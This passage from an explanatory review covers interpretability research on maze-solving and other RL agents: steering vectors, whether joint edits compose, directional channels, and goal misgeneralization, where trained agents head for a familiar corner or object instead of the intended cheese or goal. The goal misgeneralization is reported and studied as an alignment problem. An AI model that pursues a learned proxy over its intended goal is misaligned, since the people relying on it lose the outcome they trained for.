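The team then subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn to the extreme top-right. Turner wrote that the vectors have "roughly additive effects". Mini and colleagues say in their main text that the joint edit achieves both effects at once, but they make a narrower claim in an appendix heading, that the vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere".

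The vectors would interfere destructively if one edit cancelled the other, or if the two together ruined the mouse's navigation. Seeing both effects is enough to rule this out. Additivity also requires each effect to keep its size. The word "sometimes" suggests that the vectors do interfere in some mazes, but Mini and colleagues don't count how many.

The two effects may also be visible in different parts of the maze. In seed 0, the top-right vector mostly changes arrows in the upper-right quadrant, while the cheese vector's clearest effect is to turn the mouse away from cheese on the left. If the joint edit combines them in this way, the plot shows that each edit still works where it worked before. But it is weak evidence that the effects add, because testing that requires squares where both edits push on the same choice.

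At the decision square, both edits push the same choice towards the corner. Once subtracting the cheese vector has lowered the probability of the cheese move to about 0.03, adding the top-right vector can lower it by at most another 0.03. Suppose the log-odds of the cheese move are 1.5 with no edit, −3.5 with the cheese vector subtracted and −1.5 with the top-right vector added. The table gives three possible results for the joint edit.

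| Result of the joint edit | Log-odds | Interaction term | P(cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right vector has no further effect | −3.5 | +3 | 0.029 |
| Effects add exactly | −6.5 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| Top-right vector has twice its usual effect | −9.5 | −3 | 0.0001 |

In all three cases the mouse almost always turns towards the corner. The interaction terms in the first and last rows are as large as the top-right vector's whole effect, but they would be invisible in an arrow plot.

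The choice of vectors matters too, because the joint edit uses the two that worked alone, and Turner had failed to find others before the top-right vector. Turner pointed out that n vectors that compose cleanly would give at least 2ⁿ combinations, or about 5ⁿ if most could be added or subtracted at two strengths as well as left out. In this network, each vector works with only one sign, and the team has shown only one pair.

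### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published the interaction term for these two vectors. Only one of the four posts in Turner's series, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), is about the top-right vector. That post and the paper by Mini and colleagues both show the joint edit in a figure, but neither gives log-odds for the four conditions.

Bhatt asked for something close to this in a comment on the post. Let Δ(s, t) be the change in the network's output when the team adds s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector. Bhatt wrote the claim that the vectors compose as

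Δ(s, t) = Δ(s, 0) + Δ(0, t)

If the output is the log-odds of two moves, this is equivalent to the interaction term being zero. Bhatt understood Turner to claim that the equation roughly holds when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large, and wanted to know where else it holds.

The measurement would take little compute. In each of the 100 mazes, a researcher would put the mouse on the decision square and run the network once in each of the four conditions. The researcher would then calculate the interaction term from the logits of two outputs, one for the cheese move and one for the corner move.

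The researcher would report the interaction term beside the two separate effects for each maze. An average alone could mislead, because interactions of +3 in half the mazes and −3 in the other half would average to zero. Comparing the cheese move and the corner move each with turning back would also show whether the top-right vector strengthens the corner push, weakens the cheese push, or does both.

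A companion experiment could change the picture of each maze instead of the activations, using four versions that show the cheese, the corridor, both, or neither. If the changes in log-odds added up for the pictures but not for the activation edits, the failure would probably come from the edits, which only approximate the changes to the picture.

### Why the edits might combine

Turner asked why edits like these don't do damage by pushing the network's activations outside their usual range. Part of the answer may be that the joint edit produces almost the same activations as a real maze. On the starting square, adding T and subtracting V gives

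Activ(m′, c, x₀) + Activ(m, ∅, x₀) − Activ(m, c, x₀)

If the cheese can't affect a particular activation, the last two terms cancel, leaving the activation for the maze with the corridor. If the corridor can't affect it, the first and last terms cancel, leaving the activation for the maze without cheese. Both results exactly equal Activ(m′, ∅, x₀), the activation for a maze with the corridor and no cheese. Errors can occur only where both the cheese and the corridor have an effect, or, once the mouse has moved, where its position changes what either contributes. This is an inference from the definitions, and the team didn't compare the activations directly.

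If this account is right, the mouse navigates well because the network receives roughly the activations of a maze it could handle anyway. The account doesn't explain how the later layers combine a missing cheese with an open corridor.

Distance within the picture may help keep the effects separate there too. The cheese vector changes activations around the cheese, and the top-right vector presumably changes them mainly around the new corridor. Two edits can interact only in a ReLU or max pooling that both affect. The network's filters are 3 by 3, so each convolution spreads a change by one position in every direction. After the last pooling, each position covers twice the width. Changes on opposite sides of the 16 by 16 grid can first reach the same activation at about the fifth of the seven remaining convolutions, while changes six positions apart can do so at the third.

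The separation is therefore only partial, and it is even weaker because each vector covers an area instead of a point. But a signal usually fades towards the edge of its reach, so the overlap may have little effect at first. If the two signals stayed completely separate in the convolutional layers, their effects would add exactly in the linear layer that follows. Only the last ReLU, between that layer and the policy head, could then make them interact.

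This explanation is also an inference, but the two-by-two measurement could test it. If it is right, the interaction should be small when the cheese is far from the corridor and larger when the two are close together, as they must be in small mazes. If the network instead has a more general rule for adding its influences, the interaction should be near zero at every distance. A researcher could force an overlap by adding the vector from seed 1 in a larger maze with cheese near the centre.

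Bhatt suggested another mechanism, in which two subcircuits compute the cheese and corner pulls and a third sets their relative weights. A vector that acts on the weights needn't contain wall details, which would explain why it transfers between mazes. But if the weights must sum to one, the edits would interact. Suppose the cheese pull is 6 and the corner pull is 3, each with a weight of 0.5, so the log-odds of the cheese move are 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Removing the cheese pull gives −1.5. Raising the corner's weight to 0.8 gives 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. Doing both gives −2.4, but if the two effects added, the result would be −4.2, so the interaction term is +1.8. Even with this interaction, the mouse would ignore the cheese and head for the corner, as it does in the published plots.

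Even an interaction term of zero wouldn't show that the network has several separate goals. One reader of Turner's post imagined a mouse with a single utility function, where a square is worth its column number plus its row number, and finding the cheese adds 10. In this reader's view, the top-right vector changes what the mouse perceives without changing its values.

Suppose the cheese's square is worth 38, including 10 for the cheese itself, and the best reachable corner square is worth 35. Removing the cheese lowers the first value to 28, and adding a corridor to the extreme corner raises the second to 48. If the log-odds of the cheese move equal the difference between the two values, they are 3 in the original maze, −7 without the cheese, −10 with the corridor and −20 with both changes. Removing the cheese therefore lowers the log-odds by 10, adding the corridor lowers them by 13, and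 doing both lowers them by 23, so the effects add exactly. If the mouse instead always chose the more valuable square, either change alone would send it to the corner, and the other would then make no difference.

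## How late layers turn signals into moves

Mini and colleagues made all their edits about halfway through the network, with seven convolutions still to come before the mouse moves. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 project from the AI safety training programme ARENA, investigates why the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. It looks for the answer in the last layer that still has a grid, the ReLU after the third Impala block, where each channel has 8 by 8 activations. The channel numbers are unrelated to those in the edited layer, so channel 7 here is not the cheese-tracking channel 7.

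### A channel for "up" and a channel for "right"

The experiment used two mazes that differ by a single wall square. To get the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. A part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't explain why the moves differ. Channel 121's activations differed the most between the two mazes.

The author rotated the two mazes to make eight pictures and summed the channel's 64 activations for each. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 for the two pictures where the path to the cheese leads up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 for the other six.

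Summing the activations discards their positions in the grid, but this probably loses little information here, because the layer has no negative values that could cancel positive ones and the author found high values only around the mouse's position. Those values can still depend on distant cheese, because the seven convolutions after the edited layer are just enough to carry a signal across the whole picture.

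The pattern also appeared in random 25 by 25 mazes. When the cheese was in the top-right 5 by 5 region used in training, a sum above 30 meant that the path to it almost certainly led up. A high sum was a much less reliable sign of an upward path when the cheese was elsewhere.

The author put the mouse on the decision square of mazes where the sum was above 30 and recorded its most probable move. A similar test linked channel 73 to going right. The table gives percentages of the mazes in each row. "The move" means up for channel 121 and right for channel 73.

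| Channel | Cheese location | Move leads to cheese, mouse makes it | Move leads to cheese, mouse doesn't | Move leads to corner, mouse makes it | Move leads to corner, mouse doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up) | Training region | 99.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up) | Elsewhere | 34.7 | 4.4 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right) | Training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right) | Elsewhere | 33 | 0 | 65 | 2 |

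With cheese outside the training region, the mouse still goes up in about 95 per cent of the mazes where channel 121 is high, but up is the way to the cheese in only 39 per cent of them. So the channel still predicts the mouse's move in these mazes but no longer reliably indicates the way to the cheese. The author concluded that goal misgeneralization in this network may come from specific channels that stop tracking the path to the cheese in unfamiliar mazes. The farther the cheese is from the top-right corner, the less likely channel 121 is to point to it, which agrees with the regression on distances.

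The contrast between the two groups of mazes is probably somewhat exaggerated, because decision squares tend to be closer to both destinations when the cheese is in the training region, and the author didn't control for that.

The results for channels 121 and 73 were so alike that the author checked three times for a mistake. Up and right play equivalent roles in mazes where the mouse travels from bottom-left to top-right, but the network isn't symmetrical, because three of its outputs mean right and only one means up.

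The maze generator may also partly explain why the directional channels are so clean. It always leaves squares with two even coordinates open and makes squares with two odd coordinates walls. On an open square with one even and one odd coordinate, the mouse can therefore move along only one axis. The author wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel.

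### Switching channels off

The table shows only that high sums are correlated with certain moves. To test whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up, the author generated 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. (In 25 by 25 mazes, the mouse hardly ever reaches cheese in that corner.) The author compared complete runs of the original network with runs in which channel 121 was set to zero throughout.

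| | Original network reached cheese | Original network did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited network reached cheese** | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| **Edited network did not** | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Zeroing the channel raised the success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. (The four published figures add up to 98 per cent, and the author doesn't explain the other 2 per cent.) The mouse draws its moves at random, so some mazes would switch between success and failure by chance, but chance would produce about as many new failures as new successes. Here, new successes are more than four times as common.

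This is good evidence that the channel affects the mouse's moves, and the effect is in the direction the author predicted. The evidence would be stronger if the author had reported a control, such as zeroing other channels in the same mazes, because anything that disrupts the mouse's usual journey to the top-right might help it reach the bottom-right. A better test would put the cheese in the top-left corner, where losing a "go up" channel should make the mouse fail more often.

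The author also simultaneously zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. The arrows changed a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author concluded only that many channels share the information.

Zero is an ordinary value for channel 121, but channel 7 normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero creates a state that the network doesn't reach by itself. The edit may also have weakened opposing pushes together. If the pushes for up and right are 6 and 4, and an edit halves both, up still wins by 3 to 2. Of the ten channels with the largest effects, 121 and 71 go with up, 73 with right, 80 and 112 with left, and 123 and 17 with down, while 7, 21 and 35 each go with two directions. The author confirmed only 121 and 73 on random mazes. Zeroing only the channels for one direction would avoid weakening opposing pushes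 together.

### Adding up the pushes

The author hypothesizes that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different inputs and supports a particular action. An active component sometimes supports the move towards the cheese and sometimes the move towards the corner. The last layers add up the support for each path, and the mouse takes the one with the larger total.

The author's "wild guess" about how this arrangement arose was that the mouse first learned to go to the top-right, then began learning to go to the cheese. Under this guess, training stopped once the mouse reached the cheese every time, before the older tendency had disappeared.

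One commenter recognised shard theory in this account of motivational circuits that activate in certain contexts and a final step that combines their outputs. The author agreed that the theory fits well but hadn't thought of it while writing, so the resemblance is not just a result of looking for shards. The author did, however, know the maze team's earlier work.

This is the closest thing to a summation mechanism that anyone has found in the network. Only a linear layer, one ReLU and the linear policy head separate these channels from the logits. If h is the list of all the activations in the layer, the logits are

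z = b + V · ReLU(c + W · h)

where W and V are grids of learned weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Edits to two channels can interact only by switching units of that ReLU on or off, whereas edits halfway through the network must also pass through a max pooling and several more ReLUs.

A two-by-two test would therefore be easier to interpret here than at the edited layer. A researcher could zero channel 121 alone, channel 123 alone, and then both, and calculate the interaction term for the log-odds of up against down. The author didn't zero channels in pairs.

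However, even a perfect result would only show that pushes toward directions add up, not that the mouse's tendencies toward its two goals do, as the additive formula claims. Channel 121 is associated with upward moves whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, so it is neither the cheese influence nor the corner influence. Suppose an earlier layer compares the pulls of the cheese and the corner and activates only the channels for the direction of the stronger pull. The last layers could then add up the directional pushes exactly, but edits to the two pulls would still interact strongly.

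The table is some evidence that the network often settles the choice before the last layers. If channels 121 and 73 were both above 30 at the same decision square, the mouse could go up or right, but not both. With cheese outside the training region, the mouse fails to go up in 4.9 per cent of the mazes where channel 121 is high, and fails to go right in 2 per cent of those where channel 73 is high. If high sums are about equally common in the two channels, both can be high in at most 7 per cent of the mazes where channel 121 is high.

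Strong signals for up and right therefore seldom occur together. This may be partly because some decision squares don't offer a choice between those two moves. The threshold of 30 would also miss competition between a sum of 35 in one channel and a sum of 20 in the other. To measure how much the channels compete, one could record both sums at decision squares where up leads to one destination and right to the other.

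The Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* has a similar late stage. Four channels, one per direction, mark the next move at the player's square, and four more spread that signal across the grid for the final layers to use. By editing the four spreading channels, the researchers could make the player take a different move of their choosing 99.7 per cent of the time. Plans compete earlier in that network, where stronger path segments suppress conflicting ones. The maze network has no recurrence and may work differently, but the Sokoban result shows that directional channels near the output can carry a decision made earlier in the network.

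### Where the influence of distance enters

The open-field study found that cheese changes the mouse's moves mainly when the cheese is nearby, and it also examined how this happens inside the network. When its fields of 15 by 15 squares had no cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right only near the edges and corners, and had no distinct preferred direction in the middle. This doesn't fit a pull toward the top-right corner that is equally strong everywhere, at least in an open field.

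The researcher expected the late layers to lose information about distant cheese, so they trained a logistic-regression probe on each layer to detect whether cheese was present. The training data covered all combinations of mouse and cheese positions, and half of the examples had no cheese, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. But the probes were perfect at most layers and still 90 per cent accurate at the policy head.

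The probe accuracy for the policy head suggests that distant cheese has a faint effect on the output. In a field of this size, the mouse and the cheese are within four squares of each other, both horizontally and vertically, in only about a quarter of all combinations of positions. If cheese affected the logits only at that range, even a probe that detected it perfectly there would be at chance in the remaining cases, giving an overall accuracy of about 63 per cent. A probe can detect a change that is consistent but too small to alter the mouse's route.

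Trim and Grayston saw something similar in a maze with walls and the cheese in the bottom-left. They made a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the picture affects the network's output. The top-right region had a strong effect, while the cheese had a minimal one.

The next experiment in the open field measured how much the cheese affected each layer. The author put the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and compared the activations with and without cheese at every step. In the first two Impala blocks, the size of the difference hardly depended on where the mouse was. From the first residual block of the third Impala block onwards, it grew as the mouse approached the cheese. It grew most in the linear layer after the convolutions, where most of the effect was gone once the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

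This means that much of the distance gating happens after the edited layer, as the retargeting experiments also showed. It also helps explain why subtracting the cheese vector works at squares other than the starting one, although two differences can be equal in size without being the same.

The evidence is weaker at the linear layer where growth is greatest, because that layer feeds the value head as well as the policy head. The predicted reward should change when the mouse is next to the cheese, so some of the growth may not affect the choice of move. Measuring how much the change in this layer alters the logits would show how much of the growth does.

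Along the chosen diagonal, every step away from the cheese was also a step towards the top-right corner, so the cheese's effect might have shrunk because the corner was closer rather than because the cheese was farther away. Repeating the measurement with the cheese in other places would help to tell these explanations apart.

The author also trained probes to estimate the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. A probe using 10,000 activations from the edited layer accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in distance. In the first residual block of the third Impala block, a single activation gave a noticeably better estimate than a single activation from earlier layers, so the gate could plausibly get its information there. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. The author proposed isolating the distance signal in this block and changing it to see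 whether the mouse's moves change too, but did not run this test and studied only this one network.

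## Other maze networks and agents with more goals

Most of the results so far come from the n = 5 network. The fourteen others that Langosco and colleagues trained show which results depend on where the cheese was in training.

### The other Langosco networks

Turner had avoided looking at the other networks so that he could test his forecasts on them. Before running the experiment, he gave an 80 per cent chance that the cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of the fourteen. By "work" he meant that in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector leaves far fewer arrows pointing to the cheese.

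The vector did better than that. The result is vacuous for n = 1, because training always put the cheese on the corner square and the mouse never goes out of its way to reach it. The result is ambiguous for n = 2, because the mouse rarely moves towards the cheese. In the one maze Turner shows for this network, the edit changes the arrow on a single square. All the other networks responded, though n = 14 responded less cleanly. Its mouse normally heads for the cheese from across the maze, and after the edit it weakly avoids the cheese. Turner thought a smaller coefficient might work better for this network.

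Turner judged all this from arrow plots and reports it only for the cheese vector. The evidence that two vectors have roughly additive effects still comes only from the n = 5 network.

Mini and colleagues also repeated their three-distance regression on the networks from n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2, whose mice didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region.

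| n | Straight line, cheese to top-right square | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
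| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner have negative coefficients in every network. Only the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is less consistent. It is exactly zero in some networks because the fitting method penalises large coefficients and drops features that improve the fit too little.

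The n = 5 row shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the two distances between the decision square and the cheese. Their coefficients are −0.348 and −0.745 in this row, compared with −0.577 and −0.516 in the main sample of 5,239 mazes. Each differs by more than 0.2, but their sum is −1.093 in both cases, so the data determine the combined effect of the two distances much more precisely than their separate effects.

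The coefficient on the cheese's distance from the corner shows no trend toward zero as the training region grows. This is compatible with the finding by Langosco and colleagues that a larger region makes the mouse reach the cheese more often, because the table leaves out the intercepts. A mouse with a higher intercept reaches the cheese more often even if distance lowers its log-odds just as steeply. For example, with a coefficient of −1.7 per standard deviation and an intercept of 1, moving the cheese two standard deviations farther from the corner lowers the probability of reaching it from 0.73 to 0.08. With an intercept of 4, the same move lowers it from 0.98 to 0.65.

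Trim and Grayston tested one of the fifteen networks on some other mazes, but they don't specify which network. In one maze, the cheese and the top-right were equally far from the mouse. The saliency map was bright around the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it towards the top-right. If the network chose one goal and then ignored the other completely, the cheese pixels should have had little effect. But a saliency map doesn't show whether the cheese made this move more or less likely, and this is a single maze.

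Trim and Grayston tested whether the top-right corner was a subgoal, a place the mouse visits before going to the cheese. When they put the mouse in that corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51 per cent and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 per cent, which counts against the idea.

### An agent with four targets

The Langosco mice had one rewarded object. A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied an agent that has to reach several objects in Heist, another Procgen game. In a full level, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the matching locks, and then reaches a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the mouse network. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

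The student built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in their own version of Heist, where only opening chests earned a reward. They trained their agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them.

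To see how the Heist network represents its targets, the student swapped the object at the end of a T-shaped maze and compared the activations along the same route. The same channels responded to all four objects, with none dedicated to the blue key or the gem in the way that some of the maze network's channels track the cheese. The channels' average activation rose and fell along the route in almost the same way for each object (average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two late convolutional layers). The main difference was that some objects gave consistently higher averages than others.

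This suggested a very crude edit, adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. The table gives results for two layers, conv2a near the input and conv4a closer to the output.

| Layer | Constant added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
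| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

The agent mostly kept its ability to navigate. Steering vectors of the kind used on the maze network gave much less precise control.

The student proposes that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one conv4a channel, the average activation rises from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end, jumping each time the agent collects something. Adding a positive constant makes the activations look like those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This explains the result for the green key but not the red one, for which the student could only guess that very low values somehow wrap around.

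In a second, more direct test of the explanation, the student set the activations to zero in three regions of the cross maze. The agent went to the remaining region every time, although all the paths were still open. It still avoided the zeroed regions when the student shuffled the objects between the arms. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect. Setting a region to zero also erases any positive activations there, so the experiment shows that the region's activations matter, but not that the effect comes only from the negative ones.

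These results fit badly with an additive formula that has a separate term for each goal. Suppose the agent goes for the blue key when a shared channel's average is below −10, for the green key between −10 and −5, and for the gem above −5. If the average starts at −12, adding 4.8 raises it to −7.2, so the agent goes for the green key. Adding another 4.8 raises it to −2.4, so the agent goes for the gem. If the green key had its own term, repeating the change that led the agent to it would have made the agent favour it more, rather than switch to the gem.

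The spatial results raise a different problem, because zeroing a region affects a place rather than a goal. One could rewrite the formula with a term for each region that applies only while something there is still uncollected. The cheese vector also works by location. The regional terms might add up, and one could test this by zeroing one arm, then another, then both, and comparing the log-odds of the agent's first move. However, the student reported only how often the agent went where the edit was meant to send it.

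Linear probes hint that the network selects a target before it computes a move. They identified the current target best in a middle convolutional layer, with 99 per cent accuracy, and the direction of the next move best in a later fully connected layer, with 67 per cent. In a network that works in this order, edits to two pulls should interact strongly. The training task may encourage this order, because an agent that has to collect keys in a fixed sequence needs one target at a time, whereas the maze mouse could follow both of its pulls at once throughout training.

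The student studied one game and one reduced network, mostly at a single point in training, and warned that a full-size network might solve the task differently. The large constants also push activations outside their normal range, as the +5.5 edit to channel 55 did in the maze network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) documents the same problem in language models. Setting activations to zero keeps them within the normal range, so the regional experiment is the stronger evidence.

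### Edits to other agents

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft with far more to do than a maze. The author trained probes to predict what the agent would collect, craft or interact with next, and used the probes' directions as steering vectors, but these did not redirect the agent. The probes also predicted no better than probes trained on the raw observation, so they gave no evidence that the network represents a current goal.

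Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the specially trained copy.

The author also transplanted the weights for two goals together, averaging any weight that belonged to both sets. For most pairs, the agent pursued both goals. The author measured the share of the first goal's gain that remained when the second goal's weights were also transplanted. For example, if the cow weights alone raise the return from killing cows by 10, and the gain is 8 when the torch weights are also transplanted, the share is 0.8.

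This comes closer to measuring an interaction than the published joint edit in the maze network does, but returns are a poor measure of it. An agent that divides a limited episode between cows and torches will kill fewer cows even if the two influences are completely separate. Averaging the shared weights can also weaken both edits. The author compared the result to strengthening individual shards, and found no general mechanism that could be given an arbitrary goal.

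*Latent Activation Editing* (2025) edits the activations of navigation policies for groups of robots to make them safer. When the edits also changed the activations that describe a robot's own motion, the policy produced movements the robot couldn't physically make. This is a practical example of the separability problem, in which an edit aimed at one influence disrupts something else the policy needs.

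*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a second policy to choose the edits as the robots move. Unlike a fixed steering vector, which has the same size and direction in every situation, a policy that adapts its edits to the situation could compensate for context gating.

The setting most similar to the mouse's decision square is in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), where a gridworld agent can reach its goal by either of two routes. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer either route, and the researchers create a preference afterwards by editing its activations. For comparison, they also build steering vectors by contrasting activations from successful trips along each route. Unlike the cheese vector, which comes from a single pair of images, these vectors use activations from whole trips.

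### Stronger agents and more varied training

The critic who thought the maze network was too weak to support general conclusions proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to model the environment, another to predict reward and a third to choose actions. The critic expected a mouse trained with DreamerV3 on the same mazes to find the cheese far more often in new mazes, and offered to bet on it or pay a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment.

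Turner and the critic disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic would have bet at even odds that the mouse would reach the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time, but saw only about a 20 per cent chance that it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. He excluded agents that plan with their world model while acting, which he thought would be substantially different. The critic replied that DreamerV3 does no tree search when it acts.

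Nobody appears to have published the DreamerV3 test. There is more evidence on the critic's other prediction, that even a slight change to the training mazes might produce a pure cheese-finder.

Turner expected mixed behaviour to survive many slight changes, and pointed to the other Langosco networks. The critic predicted that the n = 15 mouse would reach the cheese more than 95 per cent of the time. Turner called this a nice prediction, but had found a few videos in which that mouse missed the cheese. He agreed that scattering the training cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

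They also discussed putting the training cheese in either of two regions, top-right and bottom-right. The critic expected a mouse trained this way to find the cheese well over 69 per cent of the time. Turner first guessed that when the mouse failed, it would end up far to the right and either high or low in the maze.

The closest published experiment is by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built a similar maze game in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and trained a similar network with PPO. The cheese was elsewhere in a proportion α of the training mazes, and they varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tested each mouse only in mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

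With ordinary training, the mouse misgeneralized until α reached about 10 per cent. Rare exceptions have little effect because, if the maximum reward in a maze is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. With α = 0.01, it earns at least 99 per cent of the best possible reward, so training that gets within 1 per cent of the optimum can leave it ignoring the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and what the current policy earns there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods keep such mazes and use them more often. All of them prevented misgeneralization at α = 1 per cent in this game. The most advanced one, which also edits mazes and calculates the best possible reward exactly, prevented it at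 every non-zero α tested. But the methods depend on good estimates of regret. In a game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased.

The size of the training change needed to reduce misgeneralization also varies with the game. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced misgeneralization by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels.

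These results favour Turner on small changes to ordinary training and the critic on larger or better-chosen ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual mice in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. As α rose or the training method improved, the mouse reached the cheese in a larger share of the positions. Mixed, location-dependent behaviour therefore appears under training conditions that fall short of producing a reliable cheese-finder. This partly supports the critic's complaint that such behaviour belongs to a narrow range of training conditions.

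### Preferences and the order of training

A goal can also be ambiguous because it has two visible features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and traced the preference to how the agents learn to detect the object.

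Brown and Young (2026) asked in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* whether such preferences follow a rule. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others switched to a second goal after 3 million steps. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

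Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The log-odds equal the difference between the two scores, as they do at the mouse's decision square if the cheese and corner pulls are additive. The odds therefore multiply along a chain of preferences. If an agent prefers A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 7 to 3, it should prefer A to C by 28 to 3, which means choosing A over C 90 per cent of the time.

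Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents rank objects consistently, but weak evidence for the formula. An agent that always went to the higher-ranked object would pass the same test perfectly, even though its choices wouldn't depend on how far apart the two scores were. Brown and Young also averaged over many mazes, which hides any effect of an object's distance.

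In a second model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, so a red cross scores the value of "red" plus the value of "cross". This model predicted choices better than one that also gave values to pairs of features. But the additive model also let training on one feature change the value of another, and the model with pairs did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of additivity.

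The model also predicts how values change in training. Each stage raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total score reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at 0, and the two features share any increase equally.

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Red cross, then black cross | Trained on black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
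| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage, a black cross already scores 1, so the second stage has to add only 1 more. "Red" keeps its value though it no longer brings any reward, "cross" grows stronger, and "black" gains half as much as it would have alone. Brown and Young saw all three patterns in their agents. They also found that shape usually had more influence than colour. Colour had more influence in the preference for the yellow gem, so neither feature is stronger in general.

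The persistence of old values is relevant to a guess, made in the study of the maze network's late layers, that the mouse learned to go to the top-right before it began to learn about cheese. If so, going to the corner would already have earned most of the reward, leaving little pressure to remove the corner pull or build a strong cheese pull. But the maze network had only one stage of training, and Brown and Young's features were colours and shapes, not locations. Copies of the maze network saved at intervals during training would show which pull came first.

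## Combining steering vectors in language models

The success of the cheese vector led the maze team to propose the algebraic value-editing conjecture. According to the conjecture, simple arithmetic on activations can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining it. The team's example was a "niceness vector" for a language model. A researcher would run the model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice completions, take the difference between the activations, and add that difference to the model's activations in later runs.

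Turner initially gave a 60 per cent probability to a closely related claim, that such edits could quickly remove or change the influences on a language model's decisions. On 4 March 2023 Turner cut this to 35 per cent because several other vectors had failed in the maze. Five days later Turner raised it to 65 per cent after seeing further results and learning of related work. In the post on the top-right vector, Turner also asked readers how likely it was that edits would be composable if they worked well, but gave no numerical criterion for composition. In 2024 Turner judged that the conjecture seemed true, citing later work that steered the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2.

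Single vectors can steer language models, though they work better for some behaviours than others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs of examples used to make a vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector's direction clearly separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

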